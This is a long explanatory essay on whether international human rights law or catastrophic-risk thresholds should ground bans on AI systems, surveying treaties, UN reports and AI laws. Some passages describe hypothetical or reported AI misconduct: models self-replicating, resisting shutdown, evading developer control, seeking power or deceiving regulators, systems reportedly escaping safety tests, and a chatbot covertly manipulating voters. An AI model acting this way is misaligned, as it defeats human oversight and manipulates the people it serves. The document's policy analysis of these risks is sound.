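# International human rights law as a basis for banning AI systems

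## Two grounds for forbidding an AI system: human rights and catastrophic risk

International human rights law consists of treaties and customary rules that oblige states to respect people's rights and to protect people from others who would violate them. Most of it dates from the decades after the Second World War, long before any government had to regulate artificial intelligence. In recent years, some lawyers, UN officials and civil society groups have argued that it already gives governments grounds to ban certain AI systems. Others, including many AI scientists, would base bans on catastrophic risk, meaning the chance that a system helps to kill many people, does enormous damage or escapes human control.

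Two cases show the difference. In one, a city's police connect the cameras around a public square to face-recognition software, which identifies everyone who walks through, including people on their way to a demonstration. No one is injured, and the software works as its makers intended. In the other, a company trains a general-purpose model that might be able to copy itself to outside servers and resist shutdown, though it has not done so and may never do so.

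A human rights lawyer can challenge the police cameras in the square much more easily than the model. The police are a state body, the people walking through the square are identifiable, and the interference with their privacy is happening now. The model has no victim yet, and its developer is a private company. If a regulator instead relies on a catastrophe threshold (a trigger for restrictions defined by the scale of possible harm, by a dangerous capability or by computing power), the model may well cross it, but the cameras will not, even if they are installed in many more squares.

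### What human rights law obliges states to do

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948, is not a treaty, but states turned most of its contents into binding law through two treaties of 1966. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR) covers rights such as life, privacy, expression and peaceful assembly. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights covers work, health, education and social security. The UN counts these two covenants among its nine core human rights instruments, along with seven treaties on narrower subjects such as torture, racial discrimination and the rights of children.

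A treaty binds only the states that ratify it. More than 170 states, including the United States, have ratified the ICCPR. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it. Some rules, including the ban on torture, also bind every state as customary law, which develops from what states consistently do because they believe the law requires it.

Lawyers usually divide a state's duties under these treaties into three kinds. The duty to respect a right means that the state must not violate it, so the police may not use cameras in ways that breach the right to privacy. The duty to protect means that the state must stop others from violating the right, for instance a shopping centre that scans its customers' faces. The duty to fulfil means that the state must pass the laws and set up the regulators and courts needed to make the right effective in practice. When a state must act to protect people,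 including from private companies, lawyers call this a positive obligation. Because the treaties bind states, they affect AI developers mainly through these positive obligations.

The strength of the case for a ban depends a good deal on which right the AI system affects. No public aim can justify limiting an absolute right, such as freedom from torture or slavery, so software that guided the torture of prisoners would be unlawful whatever it achieved. Privacy, expression and assembly are qualified rights, which a state may limit if the limit is lawful, necessary and proportionate. Most of the AI uses that campaigners want to forbid affect qualified rights. Police who use AI to identify people in a public square, for example, can reply that they are looking for a murderer, and somebody then has to decide whether that justifies identifying everyone else.

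The right to life fits neither description neatly. Article 4 of the ICCPR lets a state suspend some rights in a public emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but not the right to life. However, Article 6 forbids only "arbitrary" deprivation of life, so a killing in lawful self-defence does not violate it.

### How legislators and scientists define a catastrophe

California has put numbers on catastrophe. The definition of catastrophic risk in the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025), a law on the most powerful AI models, has two halves. One concerns the outcome: a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The other concerns the cause. In that incident the model must do at least one of these things:

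- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The law applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The casualty figure was negotiated. It was more than 100 people in an early California Assembly analysis of the bill and more than 50 in a later one.

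The police cameras meet no part of this definition. They injure nobody and destroy no property, they involve none of the listed conduct, and face recognition needs far less computing power than the definition requires. The escaping model fits the third kind of conduct exactly, but it meets the definition only if its escape could foreseeably lead to casualties or losses on the stated scale.

Crossing the line in California does not lead to a ban either. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. Developers of any size that train such models must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes a design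 in which companies choose and disclose their own precautions while public bodies check the claims; New York and Illinois have followed this approach. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) points out that no law in the state sets a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

The European Union's AI Act relies on computing power more directly. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and the law presumes that it has them once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a tenth of the Californian figure. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that the EU did not change this figure when it amended the Act in July 2026. A company may challenge the presumption by arguing that its model is an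 exception, and the European Commission may designate a model that falls below the figure. The Commission can also change the figure. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments were urging it to do so because tens of models would soon pass a threshold dating from 2023. The Commission had not committed to a change.

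Computing power appeals to regulators because they can measure it before anyone is harmed. But it is only an indirect measure of danger, and a poor one where developers learn to get more out of the same amount of computing.

Above the EU threshold, a company must test its model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. These duties are again conditions, not a ban. The Act's prohibitions, such as those on certain kinds of social scoring, depend on how people use a system, not on its size. The Commission began to enforce the duties for the most advanced models in August 2026. The risks companies must address include loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), so European regulators already deal with both grounds together.

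Actual prohibitions appear in a text with no legal force. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior scientists from China and the West, and their Beijing meeting in March 2024 produced IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A red line is a prohibition on an AI use or behaviour that no safeguard is held to make acceptable. The scientists proposed five:

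- *Replication or improvement*: no system should copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and help.
- *Power seeking*: no system should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
- *Weapons*: no system should substantially improve anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction.
- *Cyberattacks*: no system should be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm.
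- *Deception*: no system should be able to keep misleading its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines.

The signatories wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds. They also wanted developers to bear the burden of proving convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines.

There is no casualty figure here, and much depends on how words like "unduly" and "substantially" are interpreted. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that self-replication is comparatively easy to define because it consists of identifiable actions, but that power seeking is harder. A model that answers persuasively, or that gathers extra computing power to finish a harmless task, has arguably increased its influence, and a tester needs to know whether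 that counts as power seeking. The essay suggests setting one boundary for clearly acceptable behaviour and another for clearly unacceptable behaviour, then narrowing the grey area between them case by case. It concludes that developers of today's language models probably cannot prove that their systems stay within such a line.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The best-known campaign for AI prohibitions draws on both grounds. In September 2025, at the opening of the UN General Assembly's high-level week, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Its signatories, now more than 300 prominent figures and 90 organisations, urge governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. They include Mary Robinson, a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights; the AI pioneers Geoffrey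 Hinton and Yoshua Bengio; and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

The text lists "systematic human rights violations" among the dangers, next to engineered pandemics and the erosion of human control. The organisers endorse no particular red line, but they give examples of two kinds. Some would prohibit uses of AI, such as mass surveillance, social scoring, and giving a machine authority to launch nuclear weapons. Others would prohibit behaviours by the system itself, such as replicating without authorisation or continuing to run when humans have lost control of it and want to stop it.

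The distinction between uses and behaviours only loosely matches the one between human rights and catastrophic risk. Delegating a nuclear launch to an AI system, for example, is a use with catastrophic risk. The essay on the OECD site treats surveillance both as a use that the law should deny to operators and as a behaviour that developers should make impossible by design, so that an AI agent would refuse to track its owner's neighbours even if the owner told it to.

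After some hesitation, the organisers deliberately left the word "extinction" out of the Call. They wanted the broadest possible coalition and judged that most of the former heads of state and the organisations would not have signed a text built around it. They wrote instead about losing meaningful human control, which they saw as the precursor to most of the worst scenarios, including extinction. Early signatories had also told them that policymakers and the public would find this more concrete. The choice has a legal side effect as well, since a state can more readily write a rule about whether operators can stop a system than one about human extinction.

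The coalition is broad, but it has not given every subject equal attention. Mass surveillance, the case of the cameras in the square, is not among the six risk domains that the organisers report came up independently at each of their workshops. Those six are help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety.

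With less than a month to go, governments have announced no agreement of the kind the signatories asked for. The closest step was on 22 September 2026, when leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. They also asked UN members to consider a new international body that would convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. They said capable AI systems had recently escaped safety tests and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, which makes the second of the two opening cases much less hypothetical. But the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

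On the same day, Donald Trump told the General Assembly that his government would not take part in what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Two months later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported. Even if states meet that target, they will probably do so well after the Call's deadline.

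### The civil society case for human rights as the basis

Many human rights organisations also want red lines, based on existing law. They made the case together in Geneva in July 2026, around the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting open to all states. Days before it began, the advocacy group Global Partners Digital published *Drawing the Line* (2026), which defines a red line as separating harms that better design or oversight can reduce from harms inherent in a system's purpose. The group's examples are biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, predictive policing and systems built to manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities. Of these, only manipulation is clearly also among the six domains from the Global Call's workshops.

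Much of the argument is that states have already consented to the human rights treaties, which they spent decades negotiating. On the proponents' account, a government that bans an AI use on this basis is therefore applying an existing obligation. Global Partners Digital describes the law as binding on companies as well as states. In *Human Rights and AI Governance*, Lampell (2026), who spoke for the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL) at the Dialogue, called prohibitions or moratoria (suspensions that last until stated conditions are met) "not a radical proposition". The UN human rights chief had called for moratoria in 2021. Lampell pointed to a 2024 General Assembly resolution and to UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, in which every member state rejected AI for social scoring and mass surveillance.

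*Beyond AI Safety Narratives*, a Just Security article by human rights advocates, takes the same point further. It argues that algorithmic systems mostly cause familiar harms faster and on a larger scale, and that these harms do not necessarily require new rights or a new approach to governance.

Existing human rights law also provides tests for restrictions on rights, which must have a legal basis and a legitimate aim and be necessary and proportionate. Courts have applied these tests for decades, and using them to ban an AI system does not require anyone to invent a casualty threshold or guess how many computing operations should be the limit. For Global Partners Digital, a red line follows when a practice cannot pass these tests.

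The two grounds also differ in timing. Lampell listed harms that AI systems can already do, including mass surveillance, the manipulation of public information and the production of child sexual abuse material on an unprecedented scale. The Just Security article adds welfare systems that have put people's access to essential services at risk. It also openly questions the catastrophic-risk ground, arguing that talk of existential risk mirrors the AI industry's own story about its products and noting that many signatories of the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training were themselves building the technology.

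Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) describes a session on red lines that the UN human rights office and two civil society coalitions organised at a convention held alongside the Dialogue. Participants said policymakers should act on the harms that human rights groups have already documented rather than wait for scientific consensus. They also said that scale can matter in itself, because a practice that is tolerable in one place may become inherently objectionable once it is everywhere.

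The proponents also care about who gets to speak. Human rights law treats the people an AI system affects as rights-holders, with a claim against the state and a right to a remedy if the state violates it, while a catastrophe threshold treats them as possible casualties. Lampell asked for laws that let individuals contest and correct harmful decisions made with AI, with a clearly accountable actor behind each decision. The Just Security writers complain that the debate on AI risk leaves out those whom the systems affect most, such as migrants, disabled people and racialised groups, and want these groups' participation to be mandatory at every stage of a system's life. The Geneva session similarly concluded that whoever draws the red lines should start from what affected communities know, and should count economic and social rights along with civil and political ones.

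Some people who argue from rights also take loss of control seriously. *The AI Red Line Challenge* (Randolph and Rotenberg, 2024) starts from fundamental rights in arguing for prohibitions, but it also cites with approval an older proposal for a duty to terminate any system that humans no longer control. Rotenberg later signed the Global Call. In another session of the Geneva convention, participants asked for agreed red lines, recognition that human rights law applies throughout an AI system's life, and obligations on developers to keep their systems controllable.

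## What UN bodies and treaties already say about banning AI

A government that bases an AI ban on human rights law has to name the text that supports it. Since 2020, UN bodies and the Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the EU, have produced several candidates. Those with stronger language generally have less legal force. The bluntest demand for bans came from a UN official who cannot bind any state. The one treaty on the subject requires its parties only to consider whether they need a ban, and it is not yet in force.

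### Bachelet's report of 2021

The call for moratoria that Lampell cited in Geneva comes from *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2021), a report by the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR), then headed by Michelle Bachelet. The Human Rights Council, a UN body of 47 elected states, had asked for a study of how AI affects privacy. High Commissioners can advise governments but cannot make law, so a state breaks no rule merely by ignoring Bachelet's recommendations, though it may still be violating the treaty on which she based them.

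Article 17 of the ICCPR forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy, so any interference must pass the tests of legality, necessity and proportionality. Bachelet's office pointed out that a measure can fail these tests outright, in which case the state must not take it, although governments tend to treat the tests as a way of adjusting a measure until it passes. Its examples included a law that makes telecoms companies store everybody's communications data and a rule that makes welfare claimants identify themselves biometrically, with no alternative. Some uses of AI can fail outright too, and the office concluded that legislators would have to prohibit them.

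It recommends that states "expressly ban" any AI application that "cannot be operated in compliance with international human rights law". It separately recommends that they impose moratoria on the sale and use of AI systems that carry a high risk to human rights, until adequate safeguards exist.

The ban is for cases where no safeguard would help, which is hard to show because somebody can nearly always describe a lawful use. Face recognition, for example, can find a lost child, and Bachelet's office called for a moratorium on it rather than a ban. A moratorium requires less proof because a high risk is enough. It also covers more of the market, because vendors would have to stop selling a suspended system and police forces would have to stop using it.

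The office made a separate request about remote biometric recognition, which identifies people from a distance by features such as the face, voice or gait. It wanted states to suspend its use in public spaces (this time it did not mention sale). To end the moratorium, the responsible authorities would have to demonstrate that they comply with privacy and data protection standards, and that the technology has no significant accuracy problems or discriminatory effects. They would also have to meet five conditions that Bachelet had set out in a 2020 report to the UN Human Rights Council on technology and peaceful protest:

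- The state carries out human rights due diligence, the continuing process of finding, preventing and accounting for harm to people's rights, before it deploys the technology and for as long as it uses it.
- Effective, independent bodies oversee the technology, and the state considers requiring their permission in advance.
- Strict laws govern how anyone collects, keeps and analyses personal data, including the templates that software makes from faces.
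- The authorities consult the public and disclose what they have bought, from whom, and how accurate it is.
- The state asks its private suppliers to carry out due diligence of their own and to design for data protection and non-discrimination.

A competent and well-funded government could probably meet all of these conditions. But they only partly answer the office's own objection that the technology lets a state track people systematically and makes it impossible to go about in public unobserved, because a more accurate system is better at this kind of surveillance. A government that met every condition would still have to show, under the general tests of Article 17, that scanning everyone in the square was justified.

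The office set a far higher bar in its reasoning than in its formal recommendation, writing that states should suspend real-time face recognition until its use "cannot violate human rights". It is hard to think of any police technology, even handcuffs, that could meet this standard. Campaigners will quote this sentence while governments quote the formal recommendation, and both will be citing the document accurately.

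The 2020 report is stricter on protests than the 2021 report. In it, Bachelet told states never to use face recognition to identify peaceful participants in an assembly. The 2021 report borrowed the 2020 report's five conditions but did not repeat this rule. A lawyer who wants to stop cameras from identifying demonstrators would therefore do better to cite the 2020 report, even though the 2021 report covers public spaces in general.

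Bachelet's office gave two examples of AI applications that states should ban, but no full list. The examples were social scoring by governments and systems that sort people into groups on grounds that discrimination law prohibits, such as race. The office criticised other uses without expressly calling for a ban. It found that software for reading emotions from faces lacks a solid scientific basis, and said that police should not treat an AI prediction as reasonable suspicion in itself. A legislator who wants to forbid either use can cite these criticisms as evidence.

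The office also left "high risk" undefined, although it named sectors that legislators should deal with first, including policing, welfare, employment and health care. It did not say who would certify that the safeguards had become adequate. The report came out 14 months before ChatGPT and does not discuss general-purpose models that might escape their developers' control. When Bachelet's office warned that AI could have "catastrophic" effects, it was referring to AI deployed without enough regard for human rights.

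### UNESCO and the General Assembly

On social scoring, Bachelet's 2021 report cites a European Union submission, a study for the Council of Europe and a draft of a UNESCO text in its footnotes, so a ban that cites both Bachelet and UNESCO is partly citing the same authority twice.

In November 2021, UNESCO's General Conference, in which every member state has a vote, adopted the final version of the *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence*. Its key sentence, quoted at the time in Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation*, is "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". Some newspapers reported this as a ban. UNESCO's Gabriela Ramos said in the South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm* that such technologies are invasive and infringe on human rights and fundamental freedoms.

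The UNESCO Recommendation's sentence on social scoring and mass surveillance is advice rather than a ban. In international drafting, "shall" normally creates an obligation and "should" expresses advice, and UNESCO's members apply its recommendations voluntarily. The sentence is not addressed to anyone in particular, so it covers companies that score their customers as well as governments, which makes it broader than Bachelet's example of scoring by governments. But the Recommendation defines neither social scoring nor mass surveillance, and Ramos named no country or company that was doing either. A government can easily agree to such a sentence if it decides for itself what the terms cover. China accepted the text along with the other members, although critics often describe its social credit schemes as social scoring.

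Still, unlike Bachelet's text, UNESCO's was adopted by governments and names particular uses. A minister who proposes a law against social scoring can remind other governments that they have already agreed AI should not be used for it.

In December 2023, the UN General Assembly recognised in its resolution *Promotion and protection of human rights in the context of digital technologies* that certain applications of new digital technologies are not compatible with human rights law. This statement is in the preamble, so it does not commit states to any action, and it does not name any applications.

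Three months later, in March 2024, the Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI itself. The United States led the drafting, and more than 120 other states co-sponsored or backed the text, according to UN News (2024). The resolution calls on states and other stakeholders to "refrain from or cease" using two kinds of AI system: those "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law" and those that create "undue risks" for people's rights. ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group, and other civil society organisations strongly commended the clause in a joint statement.

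The Assembly's language about impossibility follows Bachelet's almost word for word, but with a different verb. Bachelet wanted states to legislate, so that a prohibition would apply to everyone under their jurisdiction. The Assembly asked whoever is using such a system to stop. A police force or company could comply without a new law, and a state that stopped its own police but passed no law would have done most of what the Assembly asked. The clause also covers only use, so it may not cover a firm that develops an unlawful surveillance system and sells it abroad.

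With few exceptions, such as the UN's budget, General Assembly resolutions are recommendations, and their weight comes from the number and variety of states behind them. This resolution had very broad support, including from the country with most of the leading AI developers. However, the Assembly avoided controversy partly by leaving out examples, and the resolution does not deal with military AI. It supports the principle that some AI systems must be given up, but anyone who cites the clause against face recognition or predictive policing must first argue that those systems are impossible to operate lawfully or pose undue risks.

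### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024, after negotiations that also included the European Union and 11 non-member countries, including the United States, Canada and Japan. The Council of Europe (2026) calls it the first legally binding international treaty on making AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 16(4), part of the article on risk management, requires each party to assess the need for a moratorium, a ban or other appropriate measures for uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

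Article 16(4) requires a party only to assess whether a ban is needed. The party itself decides whether a use is incompatible with human rights, and even if it decides that it is, it may choose a measure other than a ban. A government that studied face recognition in public squares, found it acceptable and published its reasons would have complied in full. The clause is useful mainly for procedure, because campaigners in a country that is a party could demand to see the assessment and object if it was missing or perfunctory.

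They cannot do so yet. The convention needs ratification by five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. It enters into force on the first day of the month following a three-month wait after the fifth ratification. Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026. By late October, the Dutch Treaty Database listed only one ratification, by the European Union, which the Council of Europe had announced on 15 May.

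The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from member states. No EU country has signed separately. Unless others sign first, at least three ratifications must therefore come from European states outside the EU, such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine or the United Kingdom. Even if four more governments ratified in December 2026, the convention would not take effect until 1 April 2027, because the three-month waiting period would end in March.

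The convention's reach will also differ from party to party. It applies to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For other private actors, each party may either apply the convention's main chapters or address the risks in another suitable way. Norway has declared that it will apply the chapters to companies. Ukraine will take other measures, and the EU will rely chiefly on its AI Act. The convention exempts national security and much research and development on systems not yet available for use, and the research exemption might well cover a dangerous model still inside a laboratory. Sanchez-Graells reports in *UN WG on business and human rights' report on AI procurement* that a UN expert group found problems with both the exemptions and the states' discretion over scope.

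### Due diligence and precaution in the 2026 report

Volker Türk, who succeeded Bachelet in 2022, returned to the subject in a report of 18 June 2026 on states' duties to people throughout the life of an AI system, from its design and purchase to its operation. His office started from due diligence rather than the right to privacy, where Bachelet had started. Companies know due diligence as a process for checking their effects on human rights, but for states it is an older legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm.

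*State Obligations in the Digital Age*, García Salamanca's legal commentary on the report, says the office traces this duty to two disputes. In the Trail Smelter case, arbitrators held Canada responsible for fumes from a privately owned smelter that damaged land in the United States. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines that it must have known were in its waters. Neither ruling depended on proof that the state itself had done the damage, which makes the doctrine attractive for AI, where a private company usually builds the system.

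To work out what the duty now requires, Türk's office relied on the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' advisory opinion on the climate emergency, adopted in May 2025. The judges described an "enhanced" form of due diligence, in which states assess risks comprehensively with the best available science, monitor them independently and give victims access to a remedy. The office applied the same standard to AI. It argued that states should take more care because AI systems are opaque and a small error rate can quickly spread through a whole population. Because researchers have already documented bias and automated errors, a government can no longer say that it could not have known of these problems.

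The report contributes to the law on bans by applying the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay action against serious or irreversible harm. According to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, states should refrain from deploying certain AI systems or prohibit particular uses where they cannot effectively reduce the risks. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre (2026) lists the sensitive fields as law enforcement, border management, welfare administration and military applications. García Salamanca writes that the same measures may also follow where a state cannot adequately assess the risks in such a field.

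That last step goes beyond what Bachelet asked for. Her ban applied only if someone concluded that an application could not be lawful, and her general moratorium covered only high-risk systems. Under the 2026 approach, a government's ignorance of the risks can be a reason not to deploy a system. Suppose the police in the square have bought face-recognition software from a vendor who will not disclose its error rates for different ethnic groups. Under a precautionary rule, they would have to leave it switched off even if no one in the square had proved an injury. García Salamanca concludes that foreseeability and precaution together effectively require states to prove that deployment is safe.

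It is debatable how much of this is existing law. A duty to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm is well established. The precautionary principle is less settled, since states still disagree about whether it binds them as customary law even in environmental matters, where it began. The climate opinion comes from a regional court and concerns a danger that scientists have measured for decades. Applying its standard to AI is an argument by analogy, which is good for welfare algorithms with a known record of errors but more speculative for systems that nobody has deployed.

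García Salamanca also notices that, at the end of the report, Türk's office did not explain how anyone would enforce these duties against a state that lacks the will or the technical capacity to assess risks. The office invited states to use its advisory services.

### Whether red lines create new obligations

Supporters of red lines based on human rights say that states would only be applying obligations they have already accepted. This is largely true of a state's own conduct. Article 2 of the ICCPR requires each party to respect the rights in the Covenant and adopt the laws or other measures needed to give effect to them. If a police force's use of face recognition violates Article 17, the state must end the violation even without a red line. When the General Assembly told states to stop using systems that are impossible to operate lawfully, it was restating an existing prohibition.

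But the Covenant mostly obliges states to achieve a result, and leaves them some choice about how. To protect privacy, a parliament might ban live face recognition in public, or it might allow the police to use it to search for one named suspect, for one afternoon, with a judge's permission. Either law could satisfy Article 17, depending on the details. A red line removes the second option because it forbids the practice in advance, including the rare use that a court would have found proportionate. Legislators may have good reasons for this, such as that a search is hard to undo once the software has scanned thousands of faces. But they would be making a new rule to protect an existing right, and it is misleading to tell them that the treaty already contains that rule.

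Several of the most useful demands have no basis in treaty text. No human rights treaty mentions suspending the sale of high-risk AI or lists what a government must do before it may turn biometric cameras back on. The Covenant also contains no general rule against "undue risks". A state must act against some foreseeable threats to people's rights, but how serious and likely a threat must be depends on the right and the case.

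The claim is weakest for companies, although Global Partners Digital extends it to them. Bachelet's office was more careful. It wrote that states have a legal duty to protect people from companies, while companies have a "responsibility" to respect human rights. For that responsibility, it cited the non-binding UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. So unless a state has passed a law, a developer that ignores a UN red line has usually not broken a treaty.

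Article 16(4) of the Council of Europe convention weakens the proponents' case. More than fifty governments took part in the negotiations, and if they had believed that human rights law already obliged them to ban particular AI uses, they could have listed those uses. Instead, they agreed to assess the need for bans. Proponents can fairly answer that a weak clause in a new treaty does not cancel stronger duties under earlier ones, and that governments often prefer not to spell out their obligations. But the clause still makes it hard to argue that states recognise a specific duty to ban, say, face recognition in public.

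Soft law can harden into customary law, which binds even states that never signed a treaty. Repeated resolutions with broad support help show what states believe the law requires, but customary law also depends on what states do. Bachelet's 2020 report welcomed bans and moratoria in several cities, but it also recorded that police in several countries regularly used face recognition at protests, often with weak or no oversight. A customary ban will not develop while such police use remains common.

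Some human rights lawyers conclude that states should write new rights. The most prominent is Yuval Shany, an Israeli law professor who has proposed an international AI bill of human rights. He formerly chaired the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the ICCPR. His reasoning goes back to a 2021 article he wrote with Dafna Dror-Shpoliansky about the formula that people must have the same rights online as offline. They argued that the formula works poorly where digital technology creates needs and dangers with no close offline equivalent. UN bodies often repeat the formula, and the General Assembly extended it to the whole life cycle of AI systems in its March 2024 resolution.

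The drafters of the 1966 covenants assumed that judges and officials would be people, so they never wrote down a right to a human decision-maker. Shany has argued that such a right is now emerging. In her report, Bachelet advised legislators to *consider* granting people a right to a meaningful explanation and a right to object to fully automated decisions. This indirectly supports the view that the right to a human decision-maker did not yet exist in 2021, since legislators would not need to consider granting rights that people already held.

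Under existing law, a challenge to a computer that sentences offenders without a judge would have to rely on the right to a fair hearing, perhaps by showing that the system is biased or gives no reasons. The developer could then correct those faults. If people had a right to a human decision-maker, the system would be unlawful however well it worked, and a ban would follow almost automatically from that right.

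Türk has taken a position between the two camps. In a 2026 speech to national human rights institutions, the High Commissioner said that evidence of AI's effects should support accountability under existing laws and "inform the development of new legal frameworks" (Digital Watch, *UN commissioner calls for human rights-centred digital governance at GANHRI conference*). In September he went on to call for international red lines (The Next Web, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). He would probably not want new frameworks if he thought the existing obligations were specific enough.

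On 6 October 2026, the Human Rights Council adopted its first resolution on AI and human rights, without a vote. In the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law*, Shany treats the resolution as a possible step towards global law on the subject. Council resolutions, like those of the General Assembly, are not legally binding, so a binding bill of rights would still need a treaty.

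The case against new rights is partly one of principle. The Just Security article argues that most algorithmic harms are familiar and that existing rights already cover them. If advocates campaign for a new right to a human decision-maker, a government can cite the campaign as evidence that its citizens do not have that right yet, and keep automating in the meantime. There is also a tactical worry, since the ICCPR took well over a decade to negotiate. The United States, which led the drafting of the 2024 resolution, now rejects international control of AI, and a treaty negotiated in 2027 might easily produce another promise to assess the need.

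## Testing an AI use for legality, necessity and proportionality

Under existing treaties or new ones, somebody has to decide whether a particular AI use violates a right. Lawyers first identify the right that the use affects, then ask whether that right is absolute. If it is, they do not weigh the use's benefits. If the right is qualified, the state has to pass every test in a series.

A single system can affect several rights, and its effect on each must be tested separately. The cameras in the square affect everyone's privacy and the demonstrators' freedom of assembly. They may also affect the right to equal treatment if the software makes more mistakes with some ethnic groups than with others.

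### AI that manipulates people

Campaigners who want to ban manipulative AI can start from an absolute right. Article 18 of the ICCPR protects freedom of thought, and Article 19(1) protects the right to hold opinions without interference. A state may restrict what people do with their opinions, such as publishing them, but may not restrict holding them. The Human Rights Committee takes this view in its general comments, which explain how it interprets the ICCPR. General Comment 22 (1993) allows no limits "whatsoever" on freedom of thought, and General Comment 34 (2011) allows none on holding opinions, even in an emergency. The comments do not bind states, but courts give them a good deal of weight.

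Suppose a government offers voters a chatbot to answer questions about a coming referendum. The chatbot works out from each conversation what the voter fears, makes up a story that plays on that fear, and includes it in later conversations without revealing that it is campaigning for one side. The right to hold an opinion is absolute, so a judge only has to decide whether the chatbot interferes with it. If it does, the government has to switch the chatbot off, and cannot defend it by arguing that a win for its side would make the country richer or that few voters changed their minds.

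It is hard to say what counts as interference. Coercion certainly counts, because General Comment 34 prohibits any effort to coerce people into holding or not holding an opinion. A prison therefore could not make release depend on passing an AI tutor's test of political loyalty. Ordinary persuasion is not interference, since otherwise every election leaflet would be unlawful. Manipulation lies somewhere between the two, and the ICCPR does not mention it. The Committee came closest to addressing it in General Comment 25 (1996), on elections, which says that voters should form their opinions free from "manipulative interference of any kind" but does not define the phrase.

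In 2019 the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers warned that finely personalised algorithmic persuasion could affect people's ability to form opinions. It encouraged states to hold public debates about where to draw the line between permissible persuasion and unacceptable manipulation, but did not draw one itself. In a 2021 report, Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, suggested drawing this line by asking whether the person consented to the influence, whether it was hidden, how unequal the two sides were in power, and whether it did harm.

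The referendum chatbot does badly on most of these. But suppose the government changes it one feature at a time, first making it disclose which side it represents, then limiting it to true stories. The chatbot still picks the argument each voter is most likely to fall for, but good canvassers do that too. Most people would stop calling this manipulation at some point in the series of changes, though not all at the same point.

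An absolute right is of little help with that disagreement, because it rules out weighing only after someone has decided that an interference has occurred. A judge who worries about forbidding too much can define interference narrowly. The judge then weighs harms and benefits when choosing the definition, without having to give reasons for the balance.

A law against persuasive AI itself restricts expression, including people's freedom to receive information. Article 19 makes freedom of expression a qualified right, so the ban must be lawful, necessary and proportionate. This is easy enough to show for a ban on coercive systems, or on covert and deceptive ones like the original referendum chatbot. For a ban on anything closer to advertising, legislators will have to apply the tests for qualified rights even if they hoped to avoid them.

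### The tests for a qualified right

The ICCPR words its limits differently from one right to the next. Article 21 lets a state restrict peaceful assembly if the restriction conforms with the law and is "necessary in a democratic society" for a listed purpose, such as public safety. Article 19(3) has a similar list for expression. Article 17, on privacy, prohibits "arbitrary or unlawful" interference without listing permitted purposes.

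The Human Rights Committee has brought these provisions closer together. In General Comment 16 (1988) it read "arbitrary" as covering even an interference that national law allows, if it is unreasonable in the circumstances. In *Toonen v Australia* (1994), a case about a law against gay sex, it explained that a reasonable interference is one that is necessary and proportionate to its aim. A group of legal experts who met in Siracusa, Sicily, in 1984 had already set out similar tests for the whole Covenant. Their Siracusa Principles have no binding force, but lawyers still cite them. Put together, these sources give five steps:

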